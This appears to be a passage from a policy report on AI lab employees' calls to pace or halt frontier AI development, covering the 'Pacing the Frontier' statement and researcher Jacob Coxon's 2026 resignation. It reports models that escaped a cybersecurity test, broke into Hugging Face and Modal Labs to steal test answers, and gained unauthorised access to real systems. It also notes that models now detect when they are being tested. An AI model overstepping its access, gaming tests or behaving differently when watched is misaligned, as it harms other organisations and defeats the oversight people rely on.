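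Axios called Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for such a mechanism. Scientific American reported that the company planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Sceptics suspected a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". The amount of code is also a weak measure of research progress, since a lab can write eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast.

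OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July was harder to dismiss as marketing because it was embarrassing. The models that had escaped from its cybersecurity test were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased system. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. They also entered the systems of a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

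OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Several outside experts thought the model might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policies, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He added that other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

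*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident probably persuaded some people to sign, but it cannot fully explain the statement, since Anthropic had made a very similar request in June.

### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* makes one request, that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" here means that AI systems do the research. The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating research in this way, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

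The signatories do not specify the technical and governance tools. Technical tools might include equipment that lets rivals check one another's data centres, like the kits proposed in *Plan A*, and governance tools might include treaties or a new agency. The signatories also don't say who would decide to slow development, what evidence would justify it, or how large and long the slowdown should be. They don't mention China, although an international effort would achieve little without it. They ask nothing of their own employers, whereas the Right to Warn signatories of 2024 addressed all four of their principles to the companies.

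Soares, who in 2025 had urged lab staff to speak out, was glad that the statement existed but thought it understated the danger. He disliked the opening, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He pointed out that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts were arguing over whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He would have asked for "the option to stop" before automated research accelerated out of control.

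Mowshowitz, who quoted this criticism in thezvi, preferred Soares's wording but thought many signatories would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop". Soares read a phrase about building on existing work to monitor new models as an attempt to suggest that the labs had things under control. Mowshowitz defended it as a way to make the request easier for the White House to accept.

Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' statement, according to Axios. The text is therefore one that more than 1,000 employees and at least one of their employers could accept, and many of the employees may have wanted it to go further.

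### Who signed

The statement had 1,224 signatories the day after publication and 1,273 on 30 July, when Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) appeared. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison.

The table shows the split of signatories by employer, from akrolsmir's copy of the first-day list, and the share of each workforce that had signed, from a slightly later estimate reported by thezvi.

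| Employer | Signatories in the first-day copy | Share of workforce, from the later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% (546 of 5,567) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% (350 of 10,473) |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% (199 of 10,219) |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

The workforce figures come from LinkedIn, so they are approximate. The figure for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, although some signatories worked elsewhere in the company. Even so, the differences are large. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' combined workforce but supplied nearly half of all signatures. Roughly 96 per cent of that workforce had not signed by the first evening, and outsiders cannot tell how many disagreed and how many had not yet seen the statement.

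Senior staff were much more likely to sign. At Anthropic, Amodei and several other co-founders signed, including Clark and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google, also signed. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the senior names on the first-day list.

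Like Leike and Schulman, other former OpenAI employees signed while working at other companies. Markov was at Anthropic, and Sutskever, who had signed by 2 August, was at Safe Superintelligence. Jacob Coxon signed while working at Anthropic and resigned in September. Kokotajlo, Adler and Brundage no longer worked for an AI developer, so they were not among the statement's intended signatories.

Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, even though two of the largest employers on the list supported the request. They may have worried about colleagues, future employers or attention from strangers. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed a public statement about the same kind of danger, though this one did not criticise the company.

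### What 70 of them added

Seventy of the first signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir preserved in full. These commenters are only about 6 per cent of the people who signed, and people with strong views are probably more likely to comment. But their comments show that a single request can cover many different policies.

None of the 70 demanded a full halt. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closest. He wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it would be prudent to prepare for either.

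Others wanted a slowdown soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had called the race "really bad" in 2025, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought they had nothing to lose by slowing down collectively.

Many signatories wanted only the option of slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet, but he thought automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that AI was doing more of the work every month and that he did not know where this would end. An anonymous colleague described a debate inside the companies over whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or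 four.

Some signatories worried about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to slow AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a careful plan to one improvised during a crisis. Dawn Song, an AI research executive at Meta, made a similar argument and warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risks. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few people. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would drive the most advanced work into private systems, where outsiders could not examine it.

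A few had other priorities. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start by requiring labs to disclose more about training and how they use their models internally. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that slowing down should mean deliberately shifting effort towards safety, not doing less research.

The statement also attracted people who had opposed stronger demands. Nanda, who in 2025 had considered a ban politically hopeless, said that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". Dean Ball had objected that only a global body could enforce a prohibition on superintelligence. Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, now wrote that a plan for slowing down could begin with just the United States and China.

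### Why the labs say they cannot slow down alone

The request depends on the argument that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition pushed labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders saw an uncomfortably high chance of things going terribly wrong. Nolan reported that the labs wanted a neutral, government-backed arrangement that would check whether a slowdown was happening and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

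Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Competition law partly answers this criticism, because each lab may stop by itself, but rivals that agree to hold back their products together could be accused of running a cartel. Two signatories, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned this obstacle, and Amodei later wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

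Labs have paused briefly on their own, so the argument is strongest against a long halt by one company. It is not a reason for a lab to avoid less drastic measures, such as letting inspectors in or moving researchers to safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the labs spend so little on safety that each would benefit from spending more, whatever its rivals did.

It also matters whether the main rival is another American lab or China. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and worried much more about a race with China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. But Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety.

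A public statement can help only if the problem is partly that people do not know what their rivals want. Jeff Klingner, another Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once staff in every lab, and in both countries, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. That may be true if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to slow down as long as the others do. The tools the signatories requested matter much more than their signatures if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the others do.

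### How outsiders read the statement

News reports disagreed about what the employees wanted. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said they had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explained that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

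Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories. "They don't want a pause," he told Nolan. He also said the statement seemed almost like a call for help from people whose companies were releasing products faster than they knew how to control them. His first remark is a reason not to count the 1,324 signatures as votes for a pause. But he had not spoken to all the signatories, and comments such as Clyde's show that some wanted a slowdown soon.

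OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement in equally careful language, and neither promised to slow down. OpenAI said that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

Hostile commentators accused the industry of virtue signalling, naivety about China and seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. These suspicions are reasonable, since a slowdown could help the leading lab stay ahead. But a slowdown would also delay the better models that the labs' future revenue depends on, and the statement contains no rules yet that anyone could check for favouritism.

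Readers of thezvi disagreed about whether the statement would change anything. One thought that employees' open letters work when they pressure management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back, but that this one was aimed at a government unlikely to share control of an important technology. Another, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, replied that public signals from experts make it politically safer for officials to act. Kokotajlo raised his estimates of the chance that governments would choose one of the more cautious plans.

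### What has happened since

By September, Amodei wanted more than the option to slow down, and wrote, "We must slow the pace." He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He believed an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

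Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. In this report's terms, Amodei was asking for oversight and a coordinated slowdown. The chief executive of a frontier lab was publicly asking for more than any of the six people who left OpenAI in 2024 had asked for when they left.

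Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Altman and Musk had responded favourably, but he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The US government's response left most of the responsibility with the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China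 for reporting AI incidents, which would add some international coordination but could not slow AI development.

Most of the practical work since July has gone into measuring what happens inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the work of AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. These figures would let governments notice that research was accelerating before they had to decide how to respond.

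Outsiders have also begun to check the labs' accounts. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to as well.

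In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

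On 22 November Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss as the measure for a speed limit. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so a better model has a lower loss. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

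Pachocki published loss values for OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from November. He proposed that labs pace their work by adopting common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to train a model that crossed a limit until the lab had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and others could see if it broke that promise.

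Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own losses. He was eager to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore obey a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

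Regulators already use computing power as a yardstick, but it has problems too. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company trained most of its 2026 Claude releases, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model, so a limit based only on computing power could miss some of the most capable systems.

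## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He also wrote that the world might need a temporary ban on making AI models more capable. None of the six people who left OpenAI in 2024 had suggested this when they left. Two safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and within days the company's chief executive said he mostly agreed.

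### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics, worked on pretraining. Most earlier critics had worked on safety or policy, but his job was to make models more capable. He had spent three years at the two companies, the last four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Equity at Anthropic starts to vest after six months, and Coxon left two months before that, so he kept none. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Sceptics often suspect that labs talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he would benefit from the industry's success, but a ban on better models would presumably make that equity less valuable.

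*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced Coxon's whole thread. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Taking the danger more seriously would address his criticism of OpenAI but not his criticism of Anthropic, whose staff, by his account, already agreed with him about the danger and were building superintelligence anyway.

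He also objected to who was making the decision. He wrote that racing to self-improving AI was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat service. He argued that anyone who tried to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no better course existed. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but admitted in private that they were afraid.

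Coxon was more measured in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would later do so, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that AI does not yet threaten civilisation.

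These remarks seem to contradict his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought that racing was itself irresponsible, whether or not anyone had yet broken a safety rule. His one worry about the present was that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. A model that detects a test could behave well until the test is over, and most proposals for oversight depend on tests.

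### The ban that might be needed

Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about coordination. He thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace. But he doubted that current efforts would stop the race from going global, and wrote that preventing that "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

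Coxon hedged this sentence heavily, saying that a ban "may" be required and giving it only as an example of the costly actions he had in mind. He did not say who would impose it, which countries it would bind, how long it would last or what would end it.

Read literally, Coxon's proposed ban would cover more than the prohibition the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025, which applied only to superintelligence. His could stop a lab from releasing a slightly better programming assistant. People could keep using existing models, and alignment researchers could presumably keep studying them. But his ban would be temporary, while the institute's could last forever if scientists or the public never gave their approval.

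Coxon was therefore asking for a coordinated pause or slowdown, with a ban as a fallback if agreements between American labs proved insufficient. The institute's 2023 letter similarly called for the labs to pause together and for governments to step in if they did not. But the letter demanded a six-month pause, while Coxon demanded nothing so definite and did not ask for a full halt.

His interviews support this reading, since in them he spoke of a slowdown and regulation, not a full halt. On 13 September he described "needing some sort of slowdown between the people building the different AIs" (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). He also told Fox News that people were "begging" for regulation (Shea, *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*, 2026).

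Coxon directly addressed only researchers at the labs. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He suggested they instead "call for different conditions", and left them to decide which ones. He did not urge them to resign or stop work, so a researcher could have responded by writing a memo to a manager.

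### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Former employees had issued similar warnings for two years, mostly about OpenAI. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely escaped them, and this time people who still worked there publicly supported Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that Coxon was "correct" that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

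Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's claim. Coxon wrote that AI developers believe AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and think that most of the danger lies in the 2030s. The difference matters for policy because a treaty that takes five years to negotiate might still help if the danger comes later, but be too late if it comes by 2030.

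Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this, since senior staff were much more likely to sign. But senior staff may also feel freer to speak, so the list doesn't measure how worried junior staff are.

According to the pseudonymous blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), another Anthropic researcher also called Coxon's account broadly accurate, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote that the labs should slow down. Earlier that week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay warning against scaling up at full speed for much longer. The post quotes him as saying that the moment "calls for extreme caution".

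In these replies, neither Hubinger nor Marks gave a personal reason for staying. Marks blamed competition for companies continuing to build, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. An alignment researcher who believes both might well conclude that leaving would only make matters worse, but Coxon had just rejected that reasoning.

Hubinger and Marks also confirmed less than many readers may have assumed. Nate Soares had argued in 2025 that officials needed to hear lab staff ask to be stopped along with everyone else. Hubinger and Marks said that AI might kill everyone and that nobody knew how to prevent it, but they did not join Coxon's call for a ban.

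Anthropic's official statement, which paddo attributes to CBS, referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but on 9 September it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, as eWeek reported.

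The day Coxon resigned also brought new evidence of racing. At a briefing on a mathematical breakthrough, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. The company had recently paused to investigate its models' unauthorised actions, but evidently this did not stop it from starting a more powerful model soon afterwards. Nolan reported that executives at both companies denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. But a more powerful model can do more damage when it does go wrong.

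### Why this warning travelled so far

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety had received about 6 million.

The blog attributes the resignation's impact to the replies, in which senior colleagues confirmed what would otherwise have been one person's word. It borrows Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion because they think they are alone, then admit it in quick succession once a few others have. Leo Gao's 2025 post, for which many people thanked him, and the July statement had already made such an admission easier, so the cascade, if it was one, began before Coxon resigned.

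In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) agreed that Hubinger's quick reply helped, but also pointed to the public mood. The Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Many people were already anxious about their jobs and data centres' energy use. Forlini also thought Coxon's confident tone made the danger feel urgent.

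Critics suspected a coordinated campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This suggests that Coxon briefed people in advance, as anyone hoping to be heard might do. Advance briefing cannot account for 169 million views, and it has no bearing on whether Hubinger and Marks were telling the truth. Coxon told ABC News that he had not been hoping for a big response and found its scale exceptionally surprising.

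### Whether he said what to do

In a *Fortune* commentary, Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon had not proposed a law, identified a project that could be shut down or named leaders who should resign. Nor had he published emails or screenshots showing executives ignoring a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that public fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he had disclosed only information that was already public.

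Coxon's thread contradicts part of this, because it did mention remedies: pacing agreements between American labs and a temporary ban on improving models. Forlini quotes his appeal to researchers at length but never mentions the ban, which appears in the post just before that appeal. Still, Coxon's half-sentence left almost every important detail of a bill unsettled, including who would decide when the ban ends. The thread also suggested nothing for readers outside the labs to do.

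The complaint about evidence is stronger. In 2024 William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models, an allegation that an investigator could check. Coxon made no comparable allegation, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to competition.

But Coxon's main claim was about what people at the labs believe, and leaked emails would hardly have been better evidence than Hubinger's agreement under his own name. People who demanded screenshots also overlooked that California's SB 53 gives nobody a general right to publish confidential documents. Coxon probably ran much less legal risk by keeping to opinions and public events.

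Forlini saw an advantage in this as well. If one researcher can speak up without proving misconduct, others may feel able to do the same. That would help the public learn how widely the fear is shared, though regulators would learn little about where to look.

### Amodei's agreement and its limits

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

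In the essay, Amodei shared two of Coxon's worries, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast. If he is right, the labs have less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

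The blog post argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed the opposite response, since his plan let training continue. It also argues that the real dispute was about control, because Anthropic would keep setting its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

Coxon disagreed, telling ABC News that Amodei's proposal was "great" and "a substantial step towards what I was talking about". The criticism about control also applies only to the first part of the plan, in which Anthropic opens itself to evaluators. The later parts call for limits agreed across the industry and then between governments, which would take some decisions away from individual companies.

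Coxon and Amodei continued to disagree about a ban. Coxon was willing to consider one if milder measures failed, but in November Amodei still rejected any general stop or pause. Coxon's ban would depend on whether the world could prevent a race. Amodei did promise to stop if AI could not be built safely, but that promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about alignment.

In the November essay, Amodei also disputed the idea that Anthropic is racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wrote that the company's "Race to the Top" instead means adopting responsible practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy. He described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. After a few such conversations, he wrote, the other companies became much more interested in those practices.

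One lab could plausibly improve the others this way, but Amodei conceded that it works best for the leading lab and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he denied that Anthropic was racing other companies in the way Coxon described, while treating a race with foreign governments as a reason not to stop. Coxon had complained of this same belief, that someone more responsible had to get there first.

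### An earlier departure from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned seven months before Coxon. He announced his resignation in a post on 9 February, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation under constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

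NE Herald's *'World in peril'* noted that he cited no specific incidents or decisions. He did mention that one of his last projects had examined whether AI assistants might "make us less human", which is a different fear from extinction. That comment encouraged some people online to guess that Anthropic's push to release products faster had compromised safety, but it doesn't show that this happened.

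Sharma, like Leike in 2024, described an organisation that found it hard to live up to its principles, and neither complaint fits easily into any of the six kinds of demand. Coxon, like Steven Adler, blamed a race that no company could safely leave by itself, so his remedy had to involve the other labs. Sharma's post drew about a million views, by paddo's count. He had been much more senior on safety than Coxon, so seniority does little to explain which warnings spread.

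### The reaction in Congress

Politicians responded within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency", and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, made a similar appeal that weekend. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation.

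Some lawmakers treated Amodei's essay as too weak when it appeared. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that they called for a ban on superintelligence and for liability laws, which would make companies pay for harm their systems cause. Liability would let the labs train whatever they liked, but it would make recklessness more expensive. It could do little to prevent extinction, because no one would survive to bring a lawsuit.

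Soares predicted in 2025 that politicians would take the danger more seriously if people inside the labs spoke plainly. Neel Nanda doubted this and expected a researcher's public call for a ban to go unnoticed or annoy colleagues. Coxon's post was noticed, and some of his colleagues supported him. But he posted it after a summer of alarming incidents and had already quit, so his case only partly tests what would happen to a researcher who spoke out and stayed.

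Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders was already drafting the bill, so Coxon helped to publicise it but did not inspire it. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed it later that month.

The bill's pause on advanced development resembles the temporary ban Coxon mentioned, but its permanent ban on superintelligence goes well beyond anything in his thread. Coxon raised a ban as a way to prevent a global race. The bill would restrain American labs even if foreign labs carried on, so it could slow the leading labs without ending the race.

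The bill was unlikely to pass, but the current OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who endorsed it were supporting both a compulsory pause that would bind their own employers and a permanent ban. They had gone further on policy than Coxon had.

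## Why most insider critics stop short of a full halt

None of the former employees in the eight cases asked for a full halt, though their demands became much stronger from autumn 2025.

| Date | Who spoke | Had they left a frontier lab? | What they asked for | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | Saunders, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike, Brundage and Adler | Yes, all from OpenAI | Protection for staff who report risks, outside testing, better-funded government agencies; Sutskever and Leike made no policy demand | Disclosure and oversight |
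| June 2024 | Thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter | Eight had; five had not | Freedom to report risks without punishment | Disclosure |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and the other authors of *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo had | Nothing in the forecast itself; an earlier op-ed sought transparency | Disclosure |
| September 2025 | Four hunger strikers | None is known to have worked at one | Anthropic should stop at once; DeepMind should promise to stop if its rivals did; governments should ban superintelligence by treaty | Close to a full halt; coordinated pause; prohibition |
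| October 2025 | Signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* | Kokotajlo and Hinton had; 15 were current staff | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Conditional prohibition |
| July 2026 | Kokotajlo and the other authors of *Plan A* | Kokotajlo had | An American–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence | Coordinated pause, then conditional prohibition |
| July 2026 | 1,134 first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | No, they signed as current employees | Tools for slowing AI development | Pacing |
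| September 2026 | Coxon | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI | A slowdown agreed between labs, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | Coordinated pause |

Reichstadter, the hunger striker outside Anthropic, came closest to demanding a full halt, but he was an outsider and would have settled for an explanation. Under the strict definition, "few" therefore overstates how many insider critics want a halt.

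If a halt is defined more loosely to include a conditional prohibition, Kokotajlo and Hinton have both called for one. If it also includes a coordinated pause, so has Coxon. Under the definition that includes both, every case since October 2025 in which someone spoke as a former employee included a call for a halt, and none of the earlier cases did.

The sample is small, and Kokotajlo appears in five of the six cases in which people spoke as former employees, so any pattern depends heavily on his opinions. They are still useful for testing explanations, because he has given his reasons at length and his circumstances rule some explanations out.

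### AI's benefits and the hope of solving alignment

People who want AI's benefits are likely to accept a delay but resist an indefinite ban. Most of the demands in the table fit this pattern. The Right to Warn letter began with AI's potential benefits, and *Plan A* would let people use human-level AI throughout its long pause. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thought good outcomes were the most likely but wanted safety mechanisms ready in case they were needed, according to akrolsmir.

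But wanting AI's benefits cannot explain why the critics of 2024 asked only for disclosure and oversight. A six-month pause would have delayed them by about six months, a small sacrifice for anyone who fears extinction.

Hope about alignment might explain more. If it does, the least hopeful people should come closest to demanding a halt. Kokotajlo is hard to explain this way because he is pessimistic but still prefers a slowdown to a shutdown. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but his overall view was "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which make a car cost more. An aligned AI might similarly need extra computing power or months of extra training, so a lab going as fast as possible could not build one.

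His preference makes more sense given that he thinks huge numbers of trustworthy, human-level AI systems could finish the work in a few years. He therefore wants labs to develop AI that far. Nate Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have campaigned for a worldwide stop, doubt that people at today's level of intelligence can solve alignment at all. They would first use biology or technology to make researchers smarter. That would probably take more than a decade, so their plan requires a much longer stop.

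*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found a similar link between beliefs about control and willingness to stop development. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8. The survey cannot show which belief came first.

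Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but he did not join Coxon's call for a ban. Pessimism about alignment is evidently not enough to make someone call for a halt.

### Whether a halt is feasible

If critics stop short of a full halt because they think it is impossible, they should ask for more as it starts to seem possible, and in 2026 they did. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American labs more feasible. Amodei supported the means to slow down in July and called for a slowdown in September. But the same incidents also made AI look more dangerous, so the timing doesn't show whether people had become more hopeful about politics or more afraid.

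Better evidence comes from Kokotajlo himself, who said he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it proved more feasible and more stable than *Plan A*. According to Axios, his group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The Anthropic employee who favoured a decades-long moratorium in 2025 also held back from calling for one because the public did not seem ready.

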